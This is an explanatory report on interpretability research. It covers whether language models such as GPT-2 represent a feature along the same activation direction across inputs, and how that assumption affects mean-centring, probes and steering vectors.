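# Whether a language model represents a feature in the same direction across inputs, and what this means for averaging activations

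## Features as directions in a language model's activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. To make this prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to describe in human terms what neural networks compute, and much of it aims to find out which properties of the text the activations represent. One common method is to average activations over many texts. A researcher who wants to know how a model represents "fantasy story" runs it on a few hundred fantasy stories and averages the activations, hoping that the differences between the stories cancel out and what they have in common remains.

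That hope depends on the model representing fantasy in much the same way in every story, which isn't guaranteed. A model might represent the genre one way in a story about elves and another way in a retelling of a Greek myth, and the mean would then be a blend of the two. How consistently language models represent a feature across inputs, and whether larger models do so as well as smaller ones, are empirical questions.

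### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. GPT-2 is a convenient example because it is tiny by present standards and a researcher can study it on a single graphics card. It is a family of four transformers from OpenAI that Radford, Wu and colleagues trained on millions of web pages and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*.

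A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("The sky is" makes three). It looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

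$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

(A rescaling step, LayerNorm, comes before each part.) *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token's probabilities.

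In this report, an activation is the residual-stream vector for one token at one layer. This vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, and 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48, according to the notes in *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 120 activations in GPT-2 small, one per token per layer. Each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text, and researchers often record only that one.

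The 768 individual positions have no particular meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. So it makes little sense to ask what the 301st number stands for, and directions in the space are better candidates for representing features.

### Comparing directions

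The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries at each position. In a two-dimensional example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. Its dot product with the activation (3, 4) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. With (5, 0) it is 3, and with (4, −3) it is 0.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them. The three activations all have length 5, and their cosines are 1 (the same direction), 0.6 and 0 (perpendicular). The activation (−3, −4) would have a cosine of −1 (the opposite direction). Doubling (5, 0) to (10, 0) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.6.

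Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 between two feature directions is far larger than expected by chance. Cosines between raw activations are harder to interpret, because the activations tend to share an offset from zero, which raises the cosine between any two of them.

Cosines also depend on how angles are measured, and training does not single out one correct way to measure them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) explains why, using the final vector from which a model computes its next-word probabilities. One can stretch or skew the space of these vectors, apply the compensating transformation to the vectors for the output words, and leave every probability unchanged. The cosines, however, can change. Shrinking the second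 coordinate tenfold in the example above raises the cosine between (3, 4) and (5, 0) from 0.6 to 0.99. The paper proposes a different measure, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its gender, are perpendicular. Vectors that point in exactly the same direction still do so after any such transformation, but intermediate cosines can change, so they are better compared with other cosines from the same model than treated as absolute measures of agreement.

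### Reading a feature and writing one

A feature is a property of the input that the model may represent. *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models* (Jorgensen, 2023), a master's thesis on GPT-2, formally defines a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers, such as one that returns 1 if the text describes an animal and 0 otherwise. This definition is broad enough to include properties that no model has any use for, so it doesn't determine which features a given model represents.

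Researchers train a linear probe to detect a feature from a model's activations. They collect activations from texts with and without the feature, label them, and fit a vector and a threshold such that the dot product of an activation with the vector exceeds the threshold when the feature is present. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2, the probe would detect the feature in (3, 4) and (5, 0) but not in (4, −3). The fitted vector is only a candidate for the feature's direction, because a probe will use anything that predicts the label. In an example from Park and colleagues, the French text happens to be mostly about men, so a probe for French could also pick up "male".

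To write a feature, researchers add a vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. They usually multiply it by a coefficient that sets its strength, and if the steering works, the output changes as they intended. In one of Jorgensen's examples, GPT-2 XL without steering produced a story about a man who walks into a bar. With a vector made from science-fiction stories added, it produced one about a time-travelling football game and an interstellar war. Steering tests whether a vector affects what the model does next. Probing cannot test this, because a probe can succeed on information that the model carries but never uses.

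### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that such directions exist is older than transformers. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that word vectors supported a kind of arithmetic. For example, the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen", which suggests a gender direction. The linear representation hypothesis extends this idea to the inside of neural networks. It is usually stated as the claim that models represent features as directions in activation space.

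Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write it as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is

$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Working out from the text how strongly a feature is present can be as complicated as one likes. Only the last step, from the strengths to the activation, has to be linear.

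*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that a model embeds features linearly in its activations from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. The distinction matters because features can outnumber dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that small networks use these almost perpendicular directions when features are rarely present together. Because the directions overlap slightly, each active feature looks a little like several others, and a readout has to tolerate this interference.

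One reason to expect a language model to represent features as directions is that probes and steering vectors often work. Another is the way networks are built, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues give three arguments based on this. A neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces a linear output, which grows with the quality of the match. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if it is represented linearly, but not if it is represented nonlinearly. And a network that gives different features different directions may generalise to combinations of features that were rare in training.

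Jorgensen adds an argument specific to transformers. The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for token $i$,

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W x_j$$

The attention scores $A_{ij}$ sum to 1 and set how much token $i$ takes from each token up to and including itself. The matrix $W$ then transforms what was taken. The scores depend non-linearly on the text, but $W$ is the same for every token and every text. If the scores are held fixed, the head is a linear map, so doubling the input doubles the output, and adding two inputs adds their outputs. It treats all vectors along one direction alike, up to scale. A head can therefore carry a feature from token to token reliably if the feature always lies along one direction. Jorgensen concedes that the case is much weaker for the MLP, which is not linear, but the MLP shares the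 residual stream with the attention heads and may have to use the same format. According to his analysis, LayerNorm hardly changes a vector's direction.

This is a good reason to expect directions, and because $W$ does not change from text to text, it is also some reason to expect one direction per feature across all texts. A single direction would be convenient for the model but is not necessary, because the same matrix can read a feature from two different directions and write the same output for both. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues note that a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the residual stream. A head that reads 64 dimensions out of 768 is unaffected by any difference between two directions that lies in the other 704.

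### One direction each, or one direction for all

Taken literally, the sum in *Toy Models of Superposition* gives each feature a single direction, because $W_i$ does not depend on the input. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues say that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If a model has one direction for stories with elves and another for retold myths, the hypothesis holds for both of those features, but the researcher's feature, "fantasy", has no single direction.

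The usual evidence, such as a linear probe's accuracy on varied text, also does not show whether a feature has the same direction across inputs. With activations of two numbers, for example, texts without the feature might be at (0, 0), while the feature moves the activation to (1, 0) in news articles and to (0, 1) in dialogue. Probes trained separately on news and dialogue would find these two perpendicular directions, and each would be perfect on its own kind of text. But a single probe trained on both could use the direction (1, 1), which gives a dot product of 1 for every text with the feature and 0 for every text without it. This probe would classify every text correctly even though the feature has no shared direction. (If dialogue moved the activation to (−1, 0) instead, no linear probe could classify both kinds of text correctly.) Testing whether the direction is shared requires comparing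 directions from separate sets of inputs, or trying a probe or steering vector on a kind of input that was not used to make it.

Some formal versions of the hypothesis do require a feature to have the same direction across inputs. Park and colleagues count a concept such as male-to-female as linearly represented among the output words only if the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman", and likewise for all such pairs. They report such directions for a variety of concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. This is encouraging, but pairs of single words are an easier test than the genre of a whole story. Their corresponding definition for contexts requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the target concept, and they say such pairs are hard to find.

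The stronger claim, that a feature has the same direction in every input where it is present, can be called the same-direction assumption. It differs from the "strong feature hypothesis", which Lewis Smith named in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) and which concerns what networks are made of. That hypothesis holds that all or nearly all of the features a network uses are directions, and that every direction has one meaning a human can understand. If so, a long enough catalogue of directions would describe the model completely. Smith considered it well supported that some or many features are directions, but far more speculative that all or nearly all are. He doubted the full hypothesis partly because a network may follow a rule, such as how a knight moves in chess, without any direction that represents the rule. In a later review of his post, he wrote that "is wrong"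 would have been a better title than "could be wrong".

Smith's hypothesis is about how many of a model's features are directions. The same-direction assumption is about whether a single feature has the same direction across inputs, so either can hold without the other. A model might have one constant direction for genre even though most of its computation can't be described in terms of directions. Or every variable in the model might be a direction, but the human category "fantasy" might correspond to a dozen of them that are active in different stories. Smith also raises the related concern that the meaning of a given direction may change with context, but the danger for averaging is that the same feature may have different directions in different inputs.

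In the evaluation chapter of his thesis, Jorgensen wrote that methods for finding feature vectors all rely on the linear representation hypothesis, but that taking the mean over a dataset requires a "slightly stronger version" of it, "that a feature is represented with the same direction across different inputs". He thought his experiments suggested that this was true of the GPT-2 models he had studied, but warned that the method will stop working if it does not hold for larger models.

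## What averaging activations assumes

People used averaging to edit pictures of faces before they used it on language models. Jorgensen adapted his method from *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016), which used models that can turn a photograph of a face into a vector and a vector back into a face. To find a direction for smiling, White subtracted the mean vector of the other faces from the mean vector of the smiling faces, a technique he credited to Larsen and colleagues. Adding this "smile vector" to a new face's vector made the face smile, and subtracting it removed a smile.

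Subtracting the smile vector also made faces look more male, because women smile more often than men in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that White used. Smiling men made up 17% of the pictures, unsmiling men 25%, smiling women 31% and unsmiling women 27%. Men were therefore 35% of the smiling faces but 48% of the unsmiling ones. If maleness has a direction, the smile vector contains −0.13 times that direction (0.35 − 0.48), so subtracting the vector adds maleness. White duplicated pictures until smiling and sex were no longer correlated, and the side effect went away.

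Balancing the data removes an unwanted second feature from the average. But if smiling itself had one direction in men's faces and another in women's, the average would blend the two directions however well White balanced the groups.

### Deriving mean-centring

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, set out the calculation for language models. They write the activation for input $i$ as

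$$x_i = a_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the feature's direction, $a_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, $b$ is an offset that all the model's activations share, and $v_i$ is everything else about the input. For a set of fantasy stories, $f$ would be the genre, and $v_i$ would cover the plot, the names and the wording of story $i$. The average over $n$ inputs is

$$\bar{x} = \bar{a} f + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$$

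where $\bar{a}$ is the average strength. If the $v_i$ are independent of one another and centred on zero, the last term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, typically in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. An average over 100 stories has about a tenth of the noise of a single story. What remains is $\bar{a} f + b$.

The offset $b$ is the anisotropy of the activations, and it is large. In GPT-2 XL it swamped the genre so thoroughly that the plain averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all pointed most strongly to the same words, such as "unthinkable" and "enormous". To remove it, one averages the activations over a broad sample of the training text, where the inputs have no particular feature in common. That average is roughly $b$, and

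$$\bar{x} - b \approx \bar{a} f$$

Mean-centring subtracts the average activation over general text from the average over examples with the feature. It doesn't matter much if some of the general text also has the feature, because the baseline then contains only a little of the feature's direction $f$, and subtracting it shortens the result without changing its direction. A difference in means works the same way but uses examples without the feature as the baseline.

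Subtracting the offset doesn't require knowing why it exists, but a blog post by ojorgensen (2023), *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, offers a plausible guess. LayerNorm rescales activations to a common length, so without an offset, $0.5f$ for a slightly loving text and $5f$ for a very loving one would become identical. With an offset $b$, $0.5f + b$ and $5f + b$ point in different directions, so they remain distinct after rescaling.

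In the derivation, the strength $a_i$ has a subscript and the direction $f$ does not. One story may contribute $0.2f$ and another $3f$, and the average still lies along $f$. This is the same-direction assumption in symbols. If each input has its own direction $f_i$, the same steps lead to

$$\bar{x} - b \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i f_i$$

Averaging still returns a vector when the feature's direction differs across inputs, but the vector is shorter than it would be if the directions agreed. The researcher doesn't know the strengths $a_i$, so a short vector could just as well mean that the feature is weak.

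### Three examples

How much harm this does depends on how the directions differ. In the three examples below, there is no noise, and every input has a direction of length 1 and a strength of 1. The average cosine between the individual directions and their mean then equals the length of the mean, so that length alone measures how well the directions agree.

**Partial agreement.** Suppose there are $n$ directions and each pair has a cosine of $r$. The squared length of their mean is the average of all $n^2$ dot products between them. Of these, $n$ are a direction with itself and equal 1, and the other $n(n-1)$ equal $r$, which gives $(1+(n-1)r)/n$. The dot product of any one direction with the mean comes to the same number. Dividing it by the length of the mean gives the cosine:

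$$\cos(f_i, \bar{f}) = \sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}}$$

For 100 directions with pairwise cosines of 0.2, this is $\sqrt{0.208}$, or about 0.46. More data won't raise it, because the value falls towards $\sqrt{r}$, here 0.45, as $n$ grows.

Whether 0.46 is good enough depends on what the vector is for. A probe that uses the mean will do reasonably well, since all 100 directions have a positive dot product with it. Steering with the mean is less precise, because a push of length 1 moves each activation by 0.46 along the feature's direction for that input and by 0.89 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular movement may have no effect, or it may change the output in ways unrelated to the feature.

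**Opposite directions.** If 90% of inputs use $f$ and 10% use $-f$, the mean is $0.9f - 0.1f = 0.8f$. This points exactly along $f$, so it is the ideal steering direction for 90% of inputs, but it has the opposite of the intended effect on the other 10%. An experimenter who reports only the average effect would find it slightly weaker than expected and might reasonably attribute the difference to noise.

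Averaging can also cancel a feature's directions completely. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, their average is its centre, which is equally far from every day. Mean-centring on a set of texts that mention all the days equally often would then give a vector with no component in the plane of the circle.

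### What the weekday circle is

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Of the 49 combinations of day and interval, Mistral answered 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then fitted a linear map from the activations on the weekday's token to a circle, and used it to replace the actual day's point on the circle with another day's. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, about as many as guessing would get.

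To distinguish a single feature that needs two coordinates, such as a circle, from two separate features, Engels and colleagues define an *irreducible* feature as one that no rotation or shift can split into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. A one-hot code for dog breeds, in which each breed has its own coordinate, splits into parts that are never active together. The weekday circle can't be split in either way, because both coordinates are generally in use and knowing one narrows down the other.

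This is all compatible with the linear representation hypothesis in a broad sense, because the circle lies in a plane and a linear map can read it. Engels and colleagues say so too, and dispute only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

The choice of feature also matters. "Tuesday" may well have a consistent direction even though "which weekday it is" does not. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) starts from seven averages, one for each day's prompts, and checks that the shortest closed route through them visits the days in calendar order. The steering vector from one day to another is the difference between their averages, and the mean of all seven is the centre of the ring. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found an "intensity" direction that varies with the radius of the circle, so that the whole shape resembles a cone. Averaging over all the days cancels the position on the circle but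 keeps the cone's axis, which might serve as a direction for "the text mentions a weekday".

But "one day later" has no shared direction. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday differ by an angle of 154°, a cosine of −0.90, and the seven steps add up to zero. Longer steps have a further problem when taken in a straight line. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two ways of moving a model's activation between the averages for two days. Following a curve fitted through all the days shifted the model's answers through the days in order, while a straight line passed through the interior of the ring and made the probability jump between days that are not adjacent.

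### Which failures have a remedy

Smiling may have had a perfectly consistent direction in White's case, but the smile vector still went wrong because the data contained a second feature that was correlated with smiling. A better baseline fixes this problem if the researcher knows what the second feature is.

Jorgensen gives a language example. The average activation over a set of sports stories contains a direction for sports, a direction for stories and the offset:

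$$\bar{x}_{\text{sports stories}} \approx f_{\text{sports}} + f_{\text{stories}} + b$$

Mean-centring removes only $b$. Subtracting the average over stories of various genres also removes $f_{\text{stories}}$ and should leave $f_{\text{sports}}$. In GPT-2 XL, this subtraction changed the words closest to the vector from the emotional vocabulary of sports fiction ("exhilar", "triumph") to "scoreboard", "spectators" and "Wembley".

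The baseline brings in features of its own, though. Jorgensen's "stories" average came from his fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories. Assuming equal shares, the subtraction gives

$$\tfrac{2}{3} f_{\text{sports}} - \tfrac{1}{3} f_{\text{fantasy}} - \tfrac{1}{3} f_{\text{sci-fi}}$$

so the vector is partly a direction away from science fiction. The words at its negative end fit this: "habitable", "sentient", "interstellar". The same goes for a popular steering vector that subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love". As ojorgensen points out, unless love and hate are exact opposites in the model, that vector adds one feature and removes another.

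Text is also harder to balance than photographs, because the unwanted features are harder to spot. White's vector for removing blur also brightened the pictures, apparently because people were more likely to label dark photographs as blurry. He could not balance even these photographs for brightness, because CelebA had no brightness label. Instead, he blurred a set of pictures himself and subtracted the mean of the originals from the mean of the blurred copies. The equivalent for text is a pair of prompts that differ only in the feature.

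Mean-centring also fails when the activations form several clusters, because it assumes one offset $b$ for all text. Jorgensen notes that Cai and colleagues (2021) sometimes needed two clusters to describe a model's activations. Suppose 60% of general text lies around $b_1$ and 40% around $b_2$, while all the fantasy stories lie around $b_1$. The baseline is $0.6b_1 + 0.4b_2$, and mean-centring gives $\bar{a}f + 0.4(b_1 - b_2)$. The extra term acts like a correlated feature, and computing the baseline only from text in the stories' cluster would remove it.

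A feature's activations can also form clusters, as with words that have several meanings, and a new baseline doesn't help with that. *Capsule Lens* (2026) splits the activations for such concepts into groups and uses the centre of each group to steer a small Qwen model towards a particular meaning. The examples are qualitative, but they suggest averaging within each cluster as a general remedy. *IDEEA* (2026) does this systematically. It clusters the activations with and without a feature, pairs up the clusters, and chooses a steering direction for each input according to where its activation lies. Its reason is that a single direction can correct some inputs too much and others too little.

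Behaviours may be clustered in the same way. For the behaviour of accepting correction, *Curveball Steering* (2026) computed a separate steering displacement for each input. The distribution of cosines between these displacements and the overall difference in means had several peaks. The displacements are changes made by a non-linear steering method, so they are only indirect evidence of how the model represents the behaviour.

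Clusters are manageable because they require only a few averages. But if the direction changes gradually with the context, as the "one day later" step does around the circle, there may be no point at which to divide the data. Describing the direction then requires a rule for how it depends on the context, which a list of averages doesn't provide.

Researchers can avoid variation between layers by working at one layer at a time, but this does not remove variation between inputs at the same layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared steering directions for the same property at different depths in four models. The absolute cosine was about 0.5 between layers two apart and close to chance between layers eight apart, except for a direction built from risk-taking personas. Averaging the other directions across layers that far apart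 would mix nearly perpendicular vectors.

Finally, a feature may need more than one dimension, as the day of the week does. The remedy is to use a representation other than a single vector. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with many possible values, allows a concept to be represented by a set of directions, a cloud of points, a flat subspace or a curved surface. It tests whether the representation captures only the target concept and whether it covers all of that concept. A single average can pass the first test and fail the second, for example by capturing Tuesday very well but no other day.

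### A formal version of the assumption

Park and colleagues write their requirement of parallel steps between words, such as "king" to "queen", as a formula. If $\gamma(y)$ is the vector of output word $y$, a concept has a linear representation $\bar{\gamma}$ when, for every pair of words that differ only in that concept (strictly, with probability 1),

$$\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0) = \alpha \bar{\gamma} \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0$$

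The number $\alpha$ can differ from pair to pair, just as $a_i$ can differ from input to input in mean-centring, but the direction must be the same for every pair. The sign must also be the same, because $\alpha$ has to be positive. All three worked examples violate the definition, including the one in which 90% of the inputs agree perfectly.

Their version for contexts likewise requires the difference between the vectors for "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", for example, to be a positive multiple of one fixed direction.

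No real model satisfies this exactly, so Park and colleagues tested a weaker condition. For each of 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, they estimated the direction as the mean of the word-pair differences. They then checked whether each difference aligned with that mean better than the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words did. The real pairs aligned substantially better for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part.

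They compared each pair's direction with the mean of the other pairs' directions. The formula from the first example shows why leaving the pair out matters. Even directions that have nothing in common ($r = 0$) have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their mean, because each is part of it. For ten pairs, that is 0.32, which could easily be mistaken for a weak shared direction.

Park and colleagues do not examine the intermediate layers, where researchers usually average activations. Being better aligned than random pairs is also a much weaker condition than the definition. A set of differences with pairwise cosines of 0.2 would easily meet the weaker condition.

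### Testing the assumption

Studies of real features mostly rely on three kinds of test. The most direct measures how well single examples agree with their average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes each prompt with two opposite answers, subtracts one activation from the other, and averages these differences to get a steering vector. It then computes the cosine between each difference and the steering vector. The offset $b$ cancels in the subtraction, so it can't inflate the cosines. But the cosines do depend on how the examples are paired, because shuffling which positive example goes with which negative one changes the individual differences while leaving the steering vector the same.

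A high average cosine is good evidence of a shared direction, but a low one doesn't prove that the directions differ. Suppose that every input uses the same $f$, with length 1, and that each difference also contains unrelated noise of length 2, perpendicular to $f$. The cosine between each difference and $f$ is then $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. The first worked example gives the same value for a large number of directions that do differ. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at what is left of each difference after subtracting the mean. If the remainders for dialogue resemble each other and differ from those for news, the direction probably depends on the kind of text. If the remainders show no pattern, they may be noise.

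Researchers sometimes split the data in half and compare the averages of the two halves. *From Stories to Features* (2026) does this to check that the vectors for neighbouring concepts are distinct, which is a sensible use of the method. But it is a poor test of the same-direction assumption, because agreement between the halves shows only that the average is stable, and an average of very different directions can be stable. In the first example, two random halves of the 100 directions have averages with a cosine of 0.93, although the directions have cosines of only 0.2 with each other. In the example with opposite directions, two halves with the same 90–10 mix have averages that point in exactly the same direction.

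Transfer tests, such as trying a probe made from news articles on dialogue, are more informative. If the model represents the feature in the opposite direction in dialogue, the probe will do worse than chance, which is hard to explain as noise. But success doesn't show that the two directions are the same, because a cosine of 0.2 between them may be enough for the probe to work if there is little noise. It therefore helps to make a second vector from the dialogue and report its cosine with the first.

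The remaining test is steering, which matters most for many practical purposes but has serious limits as evidence about representation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, for five traits in two models, that many geometrically different vectors produced the same behaviour. So a vector can steer well without being the direction the model uses. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tested a vector that controls whether a model calls an external tool. At the steps where five models called a tool, the cosine between the activations and this vector was spread out, often with one peak on the positive side and another on the negative. The suggested explanation is that the prompt format concentrates the decision in a single token, so steering at that token works even though the concept has no consistent direction.

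Steering can also fail when the direction is consistent. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) made steering vectors for Qwen-3.5 9B from different question sets. The vectors agreed moderately, with cosines between 0.30 and 0.64, but had no effect on behaviour. One possible reason is that the direction that encodes a concept need not be the one that best promotes it in the output. Another is that the rest of the model responds differently at different token positions. According to *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), the effect of a fixed direction depends on the position where it is added, and at some positions it suppresses the concept it was meant to promote. So when a steering vector backfires on a minority of inputs, the model may represent the feature as $-f$ on those inputs, or it may represent it as $f$ on all inputs while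 its later layers respond differently. The outputs alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing the activations can help.

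## Genre, sentiment and reworded questions in GPT-2

Jorgensen based his claim that a feature's direction stays constant in GPT-2 on a chapter of experiments that did not compute any directions. He ran the GPT-2 models on sets of texts that shared some property and checked whether the activations were similar. In the next chapter, he averaged the activations and tested the resulting vectors. The later experiments are better evidence, but the earlier ones show how easily similar activations can be mistaken for a shared direction.

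### Clusters of stories, languages and questions

For the genre experiments, Jorgensen used GPT-3.5 to write 200 short stories in each of three genres (fantasy, science fiction and sports). He ran GPT-2 small on them and plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep neighbouring points close together. From an intermediate layer onwards, the stories clustered by genre.

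He got similar results for other properties. GPT-2 small's activations for sentences in English, German, French, Spanish and Portuguese separated by language, with a little overlap. He also followed each story with one of three prompts: a question about its genre, a question about how likely its events were, or an instruction to continue it. GPT-2 XL's activations separated by both genre and prompt after the first layer.

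In the language plots, Spanish, Portuguese and French were an exception, because they were hardly separate any more after the last layer of GPT-2 small. Jorgensen suggests this is because they share many tokens. If so, some of the clustering comes from spelling and vocabulary, and the genre clusters may partly come from vocabulary too.

The plots show that the activations carry information about genre and language, but they reveal little about directions, because t-SNE preserves only which points are near each other. A ring of activations, like the one for the days of the week, could appear as a single connected group even though points on opposite sides of the ring lie in opposite directions from its centre. Jorgensen's thesis lists this as a limitation, noting that the plots are evidence of some kind of clustering, but not of what kind.

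Another of his experiments shows the problem. He gave GPT-2 prompts that asked it to repeat a string of three letters and ended with the first two, so the correct next token was the third. In an early layer, the activations formed 26 clusters, one for each possible second letter, the last token of the prompt. In later layers, they formed a large cluster for each correct answer, but each of these still consisted of 26 smaller clusters.

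The plot of 26 small clusters inside a large one does not establish that the model represents the answer "f" in the same direction for every last token. The plot would look this way if each activation were the sum of a vector for the answer and a vector for the last token, in which case every prompt with the answer "f" would have the same vector added to its activation, as the same-direction assumption requires. But it could look the same if the "f" direction differed somewhat from one last token to another. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring the difference in activation between the answers "a" and "f" separately for each last token, and checking whether the 26 differences are parallel.

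The same ambiguity came up when GPT-2 XL read a short passage about a family and had to name one of the relatives. In the last layers, prompts with the same answer, "Taylor", split into clusters according to which relative the question was about. Jorgensen found this surprising, since the model no longer needs the relation once it has the name. This matters for averaging because the activations for the answer "Taylor" don't occupy one compact region, though the answer may still correspond to one direction.

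### The offset, and how much context changes a word

Comparing datasets numerically is difficult because all the activations share an offset. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, reported that the vectors in GPT-2 and the earlier models ELMo and BERT are anisotropic in every layer. Jorgensen checked this for all four sizes of GPT-2 by computing the average cosine between pairs of activations from ordinary web text.

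For activations spread evenly around zero, that average would be 0. If each activation is the offset $b$ plus an unrelated part $v_i$ perpendicular to it, and the $v_i$ all have length $|v|$, the average is

$$\frac{|b|^2}{|b|^2 + |v|^2}$$

so it gives the offset's share of an activation's squared length. Jorgensen found a positive average in the residual stream at every layer of all four models. In GPT-2 large and XL it started out small and grew over the first few layers, and in all four models it rose again towards the end. The small starting value suggests, as ojorgensen points out, that the later layers add much of the offset and it does not simply come from the token vectors at the start.

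Jorgensen and colleagues found substantial anisotropy in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, but much less in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Plain averages should therefore be less misleading in Llama 2 than in GPT-2, and mean-centring has less to correct.

According to Jorgensen's summary of their work, Cai and colleagues also found that two clusters describe the activations of GPT-2 small well. When they subtracted each cluster's mean from its activations, the average cosine between activations in the same cluster fell to about zero in most layers. The activations are therefore better described as having two offsets, one for each cluster, than a single large one.

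A token's cluster depends on its context, and a token in the smaller cluster in one text was often in the larger one in another. Mean-centring can therefore leave part of the difference between the clusters in a vector even if a researcher chooses the vocabulary carefully, so the researcher would have to check which cluster each activation belongs to. Jorgensen notes that Cai and colleagues did not test whether their findings for GPT-2 small carry over to other models of its type, which leaves open whether they hold for GPT-2 XL.

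Ethayarajh also measured how much a word's vector changes with its context. In all layers of the three models, a single fixed vector for each word explained less than 5% of the variance in that word's vectors on average. Two occurrences of the same word were still more similar than two different words, but the similarity between occurrences was much lower in the upper layers.

That sounds like bad news for a constant direction, but it need not be. The same-direction assumption requires only that the activations share a component, and this component can be small. Leaving the offset aside, suppose that 5% of the squared length of each vector for "bank" lies along one direction, and that the other 95% is unrelated from one context to the next. The cosine between a single vector and the shared direction is then $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.22. In an average over 100 contexts, the shared part keeps its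 squared length of 5 while the rest shrinks from 95 to about 0.95, so the cosine rises to

$$\sqrt{\frac{5}{5 + 0.95}} \approx 0.92$$

Averaging would find the direction even though it makes up very little of any one activation. But the 5% figure doesn't show whether the other 95% is unrelated. It could contain systematic differences between, say, financial and geographical uses of "bank", and averaging would blend those.

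Jorgensen raises a different objection: the upper layers of GPT-2 should not be read as representing the current word at all, because they serve to predict the next one. This would explain why the representations of "bank" in different sentences become less similar in higher layers, since the words that follow it vary.

### Rewording a question

Jorgensen used principal component analysis to measure how similar two datasets are. He computed the main directions in the activations for one dataset, the reference, and then approximated the activations for a second dataset using only those directions. The less the approximation left out, the higher the second dataset's "reconstruction accuracy".

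In one experiment, he used this method to compare the influence of a story's genre with that of the question after it. The reference was a set of fantasy stories followed by a request to continue them. In GPT-2 XL, science-fiction and sports stories with the same request had higher reconstruction accuracy than fantasy stories with a different question. So the question influenced the activations more than the story's genre did. Texts used to collect activations for a genre vector should therefore have the same ending, or endings that vary independently of genre.

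The experiment most relevant to model size used only fantasy stories and varied the wording of the question. The reference prompt was a question about the story's genre, with an instruction to answer in one word. A second version kept the content but changed the word order. A third replaced the question with an unfinished statement, "The genre of this story is:", and a fourth dropped the one-word instruction. For comparison, Jorgensen included the prompts about likelihood and continuation, which are not about genre.

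In GPT-2 small, the activations for the second version were close to the reference at every layer. But the unfinished statement, which asks for the same thing as the reference, was less similar to it than the two unrelated prompts were. In the last layer of GPT-2 XL, all the reworded versions were more similar to the reference than the unrelated prompts were. The second version was the most similar, followed by the third and fourth. Jorgensen concluded that GPT-2 XL had learned to use similar activations across a wider range of prompts than GPT-2 small, and that larger models may be better at identifying when tasks that look different need similar computations.

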